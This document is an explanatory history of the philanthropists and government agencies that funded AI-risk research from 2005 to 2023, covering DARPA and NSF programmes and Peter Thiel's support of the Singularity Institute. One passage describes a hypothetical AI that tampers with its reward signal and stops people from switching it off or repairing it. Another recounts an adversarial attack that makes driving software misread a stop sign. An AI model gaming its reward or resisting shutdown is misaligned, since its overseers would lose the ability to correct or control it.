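# Private funders of AI-risk research before governments engaged, 2005 to 2023

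## The claim that philanthropy pioneers neglected fields, and AI-risk research in 2005

AI-risk research aims to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, by accident or through misuse. Some of it is technical, such as finding ways to make an AI system predictable and keep its goals in line with its builders' intentions. The rest concerns strategy, law, economics or policy. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a survey for donors by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, lists all of these, along with education, as things a philanthropist could fund.

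Defenders of philanthropy often claim that private donors spot important problems while governments and companies are still ignoring them, and pay for the early work until the public takes over. AI-risk research looks like a good example. From 2005 a few rich donors, most of whom had made their money in technology, paid for it. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Whether this history supports the claim depends on dates, budgets, and what would have happened without the donors' money.

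### The discovery argument

Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist better known as a critic of big philanthropy, makes the most careful version of the claim. He first made it in the magazine Boston Review, in a passage that Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). He gave a fuller version in his book *Just Giving* (2018), which he summarised in an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

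Reich begins by criticizing foundations, whose power he thinks needs a justification in a democracy. They sell nothing, so they have no customers to lose, and voters cannot remove the people who run them. The people their staff meet mostly want grants and so have little reason to offer honest criticism. Taxpayers also subsidize foundations through the deduction for charitable gifts, which cost the US Treasury more than $50 billion in 2016.

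Reich's justification for foundations, which he calls the discovery argument, rests on the same lack of accountability he criticizes. Nobody knows in advance which policies will work, so a society has to experiment, and experiments can fail. Elected officials struggle to run them because voters want tested results and punish waste. Companies have to show earnings to impatient investors. A foundation with an endowment faces neither pressure, so it can pay for work whose benefits, if any, arrive decades later. Because donors have different hunches, many foundations will probably try a variety of approaches.

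Half of the argument concerns what happens after the experiment. Even the largest foundation has far less money than a state. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, his 2013 reply to critics, Reich compared the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year in grants with the more than $350 billion that American companies and the federal government spent annually on research and development. No foundation can supply a successful invention to everyone forever, so Reich counts a project as a success when the market or the state takes it over. In his words, a private project "auditions for adoption" by the public. His model case is Andrew Carnegie's library programme, which contributed to more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917. Carnegie required each town to contribute some public money, usually 10 percent a year. After the programme ended, citizens valued the libraries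 enough to demand that their towns pay for them in full.

An audition is meaningful only if the public can see the results and reject them. Reich therefore wants "demanding social science review" of what foundations fund, instead of anecdotes, and he suggests that the largest foundations submit their strategies to periodic peer review. Public approval also provides the legitimacy that the donor lacked at the start.

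Reich offers this as a standard for judging foundations, and he doubts that they meet it. In 2013 he asked himself whether they actually deliver discovery and answered "I don't know". In a later essay he called scepticism "certainly warranted" and cited disappointed insiders going back to 1949, when the foundation leader Edwin Embree published the article "Timid Billions". Philanthropy's trade bodies are more confident. In 2021 the National Center for Family Philanthropy described charitable assets as "ideal risk capital".

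The theory has gaps that bear on AI. Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, agreed in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* that experiment is valuable but saw no reason to leave it to the rich. She proposed public grants that any citizen could apply for, with winners chosen by jury or lottery. Reich replied that the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, already does much the same. He thought foundations had two advantages over it: they cost the public less, and politicians find it harder to interfere with them. The Senate had just voted to strip the agency of nearly all its political science funding. So public money for speculative research existed in 2005, and a defender of the donors has to show that AI-risk research was beyond the reach of governments.

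Eric Beerbohm raised a different worry in Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*, that a foundation providing a public good may pre-empt the state, so that citizens hand over to a private body something they ought to provide for themselves.

Reich's argument also may not fit some of the donors who paid for AI-risk research, because they gave as individuals. He has in mind large, endowed foundations with professional staff, and would set a minimum size of perhaps $10 million or $50 million, because small foundations rarely employ anyone and work more or less as a family's chequebook. Like a foundation, a living donor doesn't have to answer to voters or customers, but a living donor can lose interest or a fortune within a year.

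Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, thinks Reich's case for philanthropy is too narrow. In a July 2026 debate with Reich, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger argued that markets and elections neglect some people even when both work perfectly. The people a malaria vaccine would save do not vote in American elections and have too little money to influence what drug companies develop. People not yet born are in a similar position, and Reich devotes a chapter of *Just Giving* to them. But he told Berger that bets on events 300 years away are largely guesswork. Both men have ties to the field. Reich sat on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy split off from it and, according to his CV, worked full time as a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and 2025. Asterisk receives money from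 Coefficient Giving.

### Four tests

The discovery argument makes several factual claims, and some can be true of a field while others are false. Four of them, on timing, neglect, additionality and uptake, can be checked against the record of AI-risk funding.

The timing claim is that private money came first. An earlier public grant or company budget for the same kind of work would count against it, so the answer depends heavily on what counts as the same kind. Governments had funded AI research and research on making software reliable for decades before 2005, so donors were latecomers if all of that counts. Counting only work on machines far cleverer than people would make donors first almost by definition. The definition at the start of this section falls between the two. It requires that the work aim to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, regardless of who does it or what they call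 it.

Calling a field neglected implies that public and commercial funders were not paying for the work. A problem is neglected if it receives little money and effort compared with what people could use well. Research on perpetual motion receives very little money, but it is not considered neglected because more money would not be useful. Budgets showing that other funders were already paying would be evidence against neglect. So would signs that more money could not have been used well, such as grants that recipients struggled to spend or a series of papers that no other researcher used.

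Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the gift. It differs from neglectedness. In an invented example, a fungus is killing a country's olive trees. Ten researchers could usefully study it and only one does, so the problem is badly neglected. A donor hires three more for four years at $100,000 a year each, after which the agriculture ministry pays for all ten. The donor has spent $1.2 million and funded twelve researcher-years of work. But one of the three would have studied the fungus anyway on a university salary, so the gift added only eight researcher-years, at $150,000 each.

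Suppose instead that the ministry had meant to start after two years, but waited two more because the donor seemed to be handling the problem. Without the gift, two researchers would have worked on the fungus for two years and ten for the next two, for a total of 24 researcher-years. With the gift, four worked on it throughout, for a total of 16. The gift left the country with eight fewer researcher-years, which is the kind of loss Beerbohm worries about, even though the fungus was exactly as neglected at the start as in the first version.

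Nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant, so evidence that it led to additional work is always indirect. This evidence includes what recipients were doing before the money arrived, what rejected applicants did next, and whether another funder was ready to pay. A grant is less likely to have led to additional work if the recipient had several offers or had already published on the subject without a grant. The effect is even harder to estimate for field-building, which means paying for the people, posts, training and institutions that a research field needs, as well as for particular results. A scholarship may have no visible results for ten years, and by then the student's supervisors and employers have an equal claim to the credit.

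Uptake is the claim that someone judged the results on their merits and that the public then adopted or dropped them. Evidence against it would include weak projects that donors funded for years without outside review, or adoption that owed more to a donor's access to officials than to the research findings. Reich warned in 2026 that philanthropists who try to change public policy or build up the state run a greater risk of becoming a "plutocratic force". Governments eventually opened AI safety institutes, but this is therefore weak evidence of uptake unless we know what the institutes took from the earlier work and how it reached them.

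### The field in 2005

Concern about AI risk was forty years old by 2005. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently clever machine could keep improving its own design and soon leave human intelligence far behind, which he called an intelligence explosion. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit founded in 2000, existed to prevent such an explosion from ending in catastrophe, according to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues). Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had described the technical goal in 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which set out to specify the design a machine would need to be reliably benevolent.

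His fullest account of the danger from these years is Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He argued that people dominate other animals because of their intelligence, so a much more intelligent machine would be very powerful. He also argued that human minds are a tiny fraction of the minds that could exist, so nobody can work out what such a machine would do by imagining themselves in its place. Programmers might build a powerful system from working parts without understanding the whole, and still feel sure that it would be friendly. He thought this confidence was deadly, and that builders who knew they did not know how to make a friendly AI would be in much less danger.

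Yudkowsky wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, there were "no existing major works to cite" on the subject as of January 2006. He had an interest in saying so, and Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin scientist whom the chapter thanks for comments, had already been writing about the danger for several years. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) objected that Kurzweil, a prominent inventor and futurist, had described disaster scenarios for genetic engineering and nanotechnology but none for AI. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses, and he wanted researchers to design machines that would have no wish to get round their safeguards. He held a university post, so at least some early thinking about AI risk began without a philanthropic funder.

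The handful of people who took AI risk seriously disagreed about whether governments should be involved at all. The Singularity Institute predicted in its guidelines that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and held that regulation was unnecessary because the leading projects would have the brightest researchers. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error, and in December 2005 he complained that the institute's newer theory still discounted politics.

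Most AI researchers ignored the question of AI risk, and the history of their field gave them a reason. In October 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. A summary of Markoff's *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005), a New York Times article on the race, called the result a major victory for a field that had "long been beset by disappointment". The computer scientist Peter Kassan was harsher, describing the quest for human-level AI as futile in *A.I. Gone Awry*, an article for Skeptic magazine.

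A poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, is consistent with the other surviving evidence from the time. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% of respondents thought computers would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. The poll is weak evidence because nobody recorded how many people answered, many were probably students, and some may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness.

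Those who expected powerful AI soon were often unworried for a different reason. Hibbard quotes Kurzweil as saying that AI would share human values "because it will be us". Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI, wrote in a 2010 essay on the site of IEET, a futurist think tank, that the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea" went far beyond saying that AI might threaten humanity's existence. He reported that most other well-informed futurists also rejected the idea, and he included the philosopher Nick Bostrom among them. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the best-known book on the danger, so Goertzel's list is at most a rough guide to what those futurists believed.

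Yudkowsky, unlike the sceptics, saw the record of broken promises as a reason to worry. He thought it showed how easily people come to believe that they understand an AI design when they do not, and he expected that mistake to cause a disaster. Whether the field was neglected in 2005 depends on this disagreement. If human-level AI was a century off or impossible, a safety researcher could do almost nothing useful yet, and it made sense for the field to be empty. A donor who paid for the work anyway was betting that most of the profession had misjudged either the timescale or the danger.

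## What governments funded before 2023

The US government spent far more on AI than private donors did, and it started decades earlier. Most of the money went into making AI more capable, and a smaller share went to research on making AI systems reliable. For most of the period, little or none went to work that officials described as preventing a catastrophe. Whether AI-risk research was neglected depends largely on whether reliability research counts as part of it.

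The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for speculative research that might help the US military. DefenseScoop (2024) traces its AI work back to its early days after 1958. For fiscal 2023, DARPA asked Congress for $412 million for AI, about a tenth of its total request (C4ISRNET, 2022). Congress was sometimes keener on AI than the agency was. In fiscal 2019 it cut nearly $30 million from two DARPA research accounts and added $40 million to them for "foundational and applied" AI. DARPA planned to use some of the extra money on software that recognises patterns in sequences of events.

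Spending of this sort does not show that anyone was studying the dangers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2016 that its offshoot Open Philanthropy should enter the field. He described AI research as substantial and growing, with plenty of academic and corporate money, and said that most of it did not focus on reducing risks. The research on reliability is harder to dismiss as unrelated to the dangers.

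### DARPA's research on reliability

Between 2016 and 2019 DARPA announced three programmes on the weaknesses of machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

The earliest was DARPA's Explainable AI program, which the agency drew up in 2015 and opened to applications in August 2016 with *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). According to DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), a budget document for Congress, most machine-learning systems give no reason for their conclusions, or give one that means nothing to users, and commanders will not rely on a system they cannot question. The agency provided funding for new learning techniques that produce models people can interpret, and for interfaces that turn those models into explanations. It also wanted a theory that could predict which explanations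 would work. The research ran from 2017 to 2021.

In August 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme on the safety of autonomous systems that learn, such as driverless cars and drones. Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove mathematically that software will never do a certain forbidden thing. According to DARPA (2017), existing methods of testing and proof worked only for systems that do not learn and that operate in well-understood surroundings. A drone that learns to see from examples meets neither condition. The programme aimed to extend the proofs to learning systems, build monitors that detect when conditions drift away from those in the training data, and automate assurance cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe.

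The last of the three was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. DARPA's (2019) announcement gave the example of a slightly altered stop sign. A human driver still reads it correctly, but a self-driving car's software took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, and a real car making that mistake would accelerate through the junction. Existing defences dealt with particular attacks their designers had anticipated, and DARPA wanted defences against a wider range. *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, a notice from UMIACS, a University of Maryland computing institute, reports that one team planned to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not get through its defences.

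The 2019 budget document and a companion volume, DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), list the funding for three fiscal years, shown below in millions of dollars. An American fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year. The last column shows what DARPA requested, which may differ from what it received.

| Programme | Announced | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 (request) |
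|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | August 2016 | 17.45 | 18.83 | 26.05 |
| Assured Autonomy | August 2017 | 15.70 | 17.52 | 25.55 |
| GARD | February 2019 | none | 6.10 | 17.24 |
| Total | | 33.15 | 42.45 | 68.84 |

In fiscal 2018, DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programs took nearly half of a $69 million budget line that also paid for machine translation and intelligence analysis. In April 2022, DARPA told the Senate Armed Services Committee that its main AI campaign included work on robustness, reliability and explanation. That June it issued *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, a call for research on AI that people would have good grounds to trust. GARD wound down on schedule. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, and DefenseScoop reported that DARPA was passing GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, which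 could adapt them for military use.

DARPA poses a problem for Reich's discovery argument that elected governments struggle to pay for experiments that may fail. The agency exists to pay for such experiments, and it can move quickly. One of its programs could award up to $1 million within 90 days for an 18-month test of an AI idea. But DARPA has to justify its research by military need. Explainable AI was meant to help soldiers and analysts trust their machines, and GARD was meant to let the military use machine learning where an enemy would try to fool it.

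Donors can take little credit for GARD in particular. DARPA presented it as an extension of technical problems from an earlier programme of its own, Lifelong Learning Machines. This suggests that the research would probably have gone ahead without philanthropists' interest in AI, though it does not rule out outside influence.

### Money aimed at catastrophe

DARPA was concerned about a car that misreads a sign, a drone in unfamiliar conditions and an officer who cannot tell why a machine made a recommendation. Its descriptions of the three programmes do not mention machines escaping human control or a disaster on the scale Yudkowsky and Hibbard had written about. None of the three counts as AI-risk research if the term covers only work aimed at preventing a catastrophe.

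People who looked for public funders with that aim found very little. When GiveWell surveyed the field in 2015, its list of funders had one entry, a $10 million gift from Elon Musk. A year later, after what he called substantial work to identify the researchers, funders and institutions involved, Karnofsky wrote that some government funders were interested but "appear to operate under heavy constraints". He did not name the funders or describe the constraints, so his remark is hard to check. He may have been thinking of requirements such as DARPA's need for a military purpose.

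Karnofsky was arguing for a decision he favoured, and a finding of neglect helped his argument. But he qualified the claim, calling the cause highly neglected "in important respects", and set out what he thought was missing. He wanted more technical researchers working full time on reducing risks, led by prominent figures in machine learning. He also wanted institutions with real policy expertise to consider how governments and companies should respond if AI began to transform the world.

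One of his technical examples describes a very different problem from a misread stop sign. Some AI systems learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A sufficiently capable system might tamper with whatever measures the reward so that it always registered the maximum, and then keep people from switching the system off or repairing it. The system would not be malfunctioning, because it would be doing exactly what its designers had formally specified. Neither better perception nor a defence against hostile outsiders would prevent this.

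DARPA once planned work close to this subject. Its fiscal 2019 plans included "human-aligned agent technologies" that would learn to support individual operators in planning tasks. This was part of an $8.6 million programme on cooperation between people and machines, and the agency presented it as a way to make better teammates.

The best early count of spending on AI safety, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), used a narrow definition. It added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that machines far more intelligent than people would destroy humanity or ruin its future. The total for 2016 was about $6.6 million, including spending by companies. The count left out work on verification, control, auditing and transparency done for other reasons, because the relevance of mainstream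 computer science is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to find.

Both grounds are reasonable, and the count was meant to help a particular community see how it was spending its money. But it has a serious weakness as a measure of neglect. Projects qualified if they described themselves as AI safety work or if people in the field did, so the count measured membership of a community as much as the amount of useful research. The survey included an organisation that taught rational thinking, which its author thought might account for more than a tenth of all spending in 2017, but excluded military-funded programmes to prove that a neural network would behave safely.

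### The programme that a donor and a government shared

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited universities and other non-profit bodies to apply to a programme with both government and private backing. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna make many of their gifts.

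Researchers usually evaluate a machine learning system by scoring it on a fixed set of test examples. A good score gives limited assurance about conditions outside the test set, and a proof covering every possible input may be infeasible. NSF therefore wanted researchers to test systems under realistic but pessimistic conditions, watch for strange behaviour after release and, in some cases, reverse-engineer a trained system's internal logic. Applicants had to define safety in plain English, list their assumptions about the system's surroundings and say how they would check their results. For the larger grants, they also had to experiment on a real system.

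Most of this would also have fitted Assured Autonomy, which used the same phrase, "learning-enabled systems". Michael Littman of NSF described the programme to Federal News Network in similarly practical terms, as an attempt to bring to software the safety principles that engineers use for bridges and aircraft. But NSF's list of failures to prevent included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which fairly describes Karnofsky's example of the tampered reward. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which was the subject of GARD, and projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy.

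The budget was $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. In each round NSF expected to make up to five grants of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million, for a maximum of $10 million per round. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme. This was probably part of the $20 million, though neither the call nor the grant notice makes that clear. NSF gave $20 million as the total for all projects under the call and told recipients to acknowledge that the donors had paid for part of their work. Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the cost if its money was included in the $20 million, or a fifth if it was additional.

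The donor gave $5 million but had almost no say in who received the grants. NSF ran the review and made the final decisions. It usually consults three to ten outside experts on each proposal. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could watch and could read the proposals and the reviews, with the reviewers' names removed. Their employees could not take part in any application, even unpaid. NSF also agreed to share information from the recipients' progress reports. This arrangement is much closer to the independent scrutiny that Reich wants for foundations than a donor's private choice would be.

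The first round paid $10.9 million to 11 projects. Judging by NSF's summaries, most were engineering research. A University of Virginia team planned to look for rare situations that make self-driving cars fail, and a team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to study power systems under unusual stress. Princeton researchers planned to build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary. Two of the summaries concern systems that generate text or other content. For one of these projects, which has "Near and Long Term" in its title, Harvard researchers promised mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour.

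It is unclear how much of this work depended on the donor. DARPA had been funding research with almost the same aims since 2017, so the US government did not need a philanthropist to persuade it that learning systems should be safe. But NSF is a civilian agency that does not need a military purpose, and it designed the programme around goals it shared with its partners. The donor's quarter of the money may have bought some influence over the subject as well as extra grants.

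### What the broad definition changes

Open Philanthropy classed its gift to NSF as spending on potential risks from advanced AI. It did the same with a $309,441 grant to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for research on machine learning in safety-critical settings. If Open Philanthropy's $5 million counts as AI-risk funding, NSF's own money for the same projects arguably should too. And if those projects count, there is a strong case for including Assured Autonomy, which aimed to guarantee the safety of much the same kind of system.

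The donors' research agendas overlapped with work that governments funded. In 2016 Karnofsky listed technical problems that might be worth a philanthropist's money, including making machine learning easier to understand, making it robust to large changes in its inputs or at least able to detect them, and formally verifying learning systems. DARPA invited proposals on the first of these within months, and its Assured Autonomy program later covered the other two. The grant competition that Musk funded in 2015 also included verification and security against manipulation among its topics.

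On the broad definition, public money may have overtaken private money quite early. The 2017 survey forecast that the narrow field would spend $10.5 million that year. DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programmes received $33.15 million in fiscal 2018. If just under a third of their spending was relevant to advanced AI, they would have matched the whole field. The comparison is rough because the survey's author called the forecast a very loose guess, the two years only partly overlap, and grants that donors announced later in 2017 are missing. A higher private total would raise the share of DARPA's work that has to be relevant, while including other agencies and countries would lower it.

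Nobody has established what that share was. A proof that a drone will stay inside its permitted airspace could yield methods for controlling much more capable systems, or it could depend too heavily on the details of drones to be useful for them. DARPA also paid for prototypes and interfaces with a narrow military use. It is also unclear whether the donors' projects will apply to more capable systems. Karnofsky wrote that he had once given significant weight to the argument that future AI would differ too much from existing systems for early technical work to matter. He changed his mind partly because he came to think there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

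The broad definition is better for judging neglect, provided it includes only research with a plausible bearing on advanced AI. Neglect depends on how much useful work goes unfunded, and a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs is equally useful whether its funder was worried about human extinction or drone crashes. The funder's motive matters more to the history of who saw the danger first.

By that standard, neglect varied by topic. Once DARPA's programmes were running, donors could not assume that research on explanation, verification or robustness would go unfunded. The donors' head start was short, since DARPA drew up its Explainable AI programme in the year of Musk's gift. Much less public money went to research on systems that skilfully pursue the wrong goal, or on how governments should prepare for very powerful AI.

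The choice of definition matters less for the donors' first decade, because none of these programmes existed yet. Governments had long funded research on reliable software, but according to DARPA the resulting methods did not work on machines that learn.

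## Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute: one large patron and matched donations

Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute with Eliezer Yudkowsky in July 2000 and were its first patrons. They were funding an attempt to build advanced AI. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated its purpose on its tax returns for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it began developing a programming language, Flare, to help do this, and cancelled it in 2003.

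By then Yudkowsky had realized that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality. Its builders would have to work out how to give it good goals before they switched it on, so safety became the institute's main problem. The institute still hoped to build the machine itself.

The Singularity Institute had very little money for either task. At the end of 2004 it held about $32,000, according to *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of its tax returns by Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, much closer to people who had grown rich from technology.

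### Thiel's gifts

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, met Yudkowsky in 2005. He began funding the institute that year, according to a passage from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* reproduced in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. He started with a matching challenge, offering to match other people's gifts dollar for dollar, up to $100,000, between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. Other donors gave at least that much, so the challenge brought in at least $200,000, about six times what the institute had held a year earlier. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers shortly before the challenge closed.

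In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Reinhart found that these three supplied most of that year's donations. In February 2011 the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky, who was assessing it for GiveWell, that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the past year. Karnofsky (2011) published these figures as rough estimates, and the institute's tax return for 2010 shows a higher income. Thiel made his last large offer in the winter of 2013–14, when he agreed to match up to $250,000 in donations, and his support ended in 2015. *Top Contributors*, published by the institute under the name it took in 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in all.

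The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give the institute's income from 2010. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

| Year | Donations | Total revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 756 | 915 | 645 | 440 |
| 2011 | 664 | 946 | 956 | 430 |
| 2012 | 1,006 | 1,634 | 1,314 | 752 |
| 2013 | 1,329 | 1,722 | 702 | 1,778 |
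| 2014 | 1,238 | 1,128 | 948 | 2,186 |
| 2015 | 1,584 | 1,659 | 1,653 | 2,257 |

Donations over the six years came to almost $6.6 million. All of Thiel's donations together would make up only a quarter of that, and some of them came before 2010. His money mattered most at the start. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of Reinhart's analysis, concluded that the institute could not have offered the services it did without his initial support. That is plausible for an organisation with $32,000, but Zahra and Cartmell together gave more than Thiel in 2007, so he was not the only person willing to fund it.

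### Why a charity with one big donor needs small ones

Thiel could easily have paid the institute's whole budget, but US tax law gave the institute a reason to want other donors. To count as publicly supported, a charity has to show the Internal Revenue Service that its money comes from a reasonably broad public. If it fails, it normally becomes a private foundation. It then pays tax on its investment income, and its donors face tighter limits on their deductions.

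Under the usual test, at least a third of the charity's support over five years, the current one and the four before it, must be public support. A large donor's gifts count in full towards total support, but they count as public support only up to 2 percent of that total. Larger gifts are legal, but the part above 2 percent makes the test harder to pass. Grants from governments and from most other publicly supported charities are exempt from the limit. A charity that falls short of a third can still qualify with as little as 10 percent if it can show that it actively seeks money from the public and meets some other conditions.

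Suppose a charity raises $2 million over five years. One patron gives $1.5 million, and 250 other people give $2,000 each, for a total of $500,000. Only $40,000 of the patron's money, or 2 percent of the $2 million, counts as public support. That brings public support to $540,000, or 27 percent, which is below the one-third mark.

If the patron had instead matched the small donors dollar for dollar, total support would have been $1 million. Only $20,000 of the patron's gift would have counted as public support, bringing public support to $520,000, or 52 percent of the total. With $500,000 in small gifts, the patron could give at most about $1.1 million before public support fell below a third of the total. Each extra dollar from a small donor therefore lets the patron give about $2.19 more.

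By 2011 the institute was telling supporters that it was running short of public support and that small gifts would let it accept more from its major donors. A one-to-one match helped because it paired each of the patron's dollars with one from another donor that would usually count in full as public support.

### Whether matching raised new money

A match also gives small donors a reason to give, since each of their dollars seems to bring in another. But a donated dollar does this only if the patron would otherwise have kept the matching money or spent it elsewhere. If Thiel would have given $100,000 anyway, the people who responded to his challenge added only their own gifts. They may also have given earlier than they had planned, in which case the institute raised more that winter and less the following year.

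From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, the entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans matched donations up to $125,000. In summer 2011, about twenty other backers offered to match a further $125,000. A reader on LessWrong, the institute's discussion site, asked what these backers would do with the money if nobody took up the offer, and why they would not just donate it afterwards. A backer who was supplying about 1 percent of the sum replied that he had a non-binding plan to give in proportion to what the appeal raised and spend the rest on a party. His contribution, at least, may have depended on what others gave.

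Donations fell by 12 percent in 2011, although the year included the whole summer match and most of the days of the earlier one. A fall would be expected if donors had moved their gifts forward, but this is weak evidence because so much of the total came from a few people that a single large gift could have reversed the fall.

For 2013–14, Thiel again offered to match donations dollar for dollar, but he would give three dollars for each dollar from a "new large donor" (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013). This meant someone who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000. He was paying a premium for new donors, whose gifts the institute was less likely to have received anyway.

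The higher rate also makes the result hard to interpret. The institute announced that it had reached the $250,000 cap. At one to one, other donors would have had to give $250,000 to reach it, but at three to one they would have needed only about $83,000. The institute had not expected to reach the cap without substantial use of the higher rate, so other donors probably gave an amount between the two. Around the same time Jed McCaleb, who created the digital currency Ripple, gave the institute about $500,000 worth of it, though it is unknown whether the match attracted him. Without that gift, donations in 2014 would have been little more than half those of 2013.

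The institute's 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120, compared with $2.5 million two years earlier. In a retrospective, which Timelines summarises, the institute suggested that donors had less left to give because they had already given in response to earlier urgent appeals. It also suggested that there was a shortage of matching offers in which the matching money would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Its other explanations were falling cryptocurrency prices, a change in tax law and its decision to keep most of its research private. With so many possible causes, the retrospective does not show how much of the matched giving would have come later anyway.

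Matching also appeals to a patron because other people's willingness to donate is a check on his own judgement. Here it was a poor check, because many of the institute's smaller donors had found it through Yudkowsky's writing and few could assess its research. It fell far short of the social science review that Reich wants for foundations.

### What the money bought

Most of the institute's spending in these years went on a small staff and an annual conference. Salaries were modest for one of the most expensive regions in the United States. In early 2011 Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month and gave them room and board, with a further $1,500 a month for a few.

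The conference, the Singularity Summit, began at Stanford University in May 2006, with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil as partners. The 2007 event cost about $102,000. The institute began charging for tickets and taking sponsorship in 2008, and by 2010 the Summit was making a surplus. It appealed to a much broader crowd than people worried about AI, and in December 2012 the institute sold it to Singularity University, an unrelated organisation. Its most important effect may have been on its audience. Timelines quotes the view that it played "a key causal role" both in getting the physicist Max Tegmark interested in AI risk and in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, which later ran the grant competition that Elon Musk funded.

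Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, using essays on human reasoning that he had written for another blog. The site was only indirectly connected with AI, but it became the institute's main source of recruits. Many of the visiting fellows, and apparently many donors, first heard of the institute there. From 2010, Yudkowsky also wrote a novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction, which introduced several of the larger donors to his work and was probably a very cost-effective way to raise money.

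The research output was smaller. In 2009 the institute's researchers presented four papers at two conferences on computing and philosophy, on subjects such as arms control and the ethics of superintelligent machines. That December, the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook, discussed Friendly AI for the first time and cited Yudkowsky. This is the best early evidence of what Reich calls uptake, because Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the textbook, were prominent AI researchers with no obligation to the institute.

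Although the institute worried about other people's AI projects, in 2008 it gave a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel to build a general AI. Goertzel was then the institute's director of research, and he later attacked its "Scary Idea" in the essay discussed earlier. The institute later played down OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

### The theft

In November 2009 Amy Willey, an intern, discovered that someone had been stealing from the institute. Its tax return for the year reported a loss of $118,803, close to a fifth of its gross receipts and almost as much as Thiel had given in 2007. Timelines quotes one account in which the thief was a contractor and another in which two former employees were responsible. The institute went to court to recover the money. It also hired Willey as chief compliance officer, merged its bank accounts and had three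 or four people check them regularly.

The Singularity Institute was slower to have outsiders examine its finances. A reader commenting on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* in 2012 reported that a friend who studied accounting could find no sign of an independent audit and had advised against donating for that reason alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists reports starting with an outside accountant's review for 2012. A review is less thorough than an audit, and the first audit covers 2016, after Thiel had stopped giving. A professional grantmaker would probably have asked for an audit much earlier.

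### Karnofsky's case against the institute

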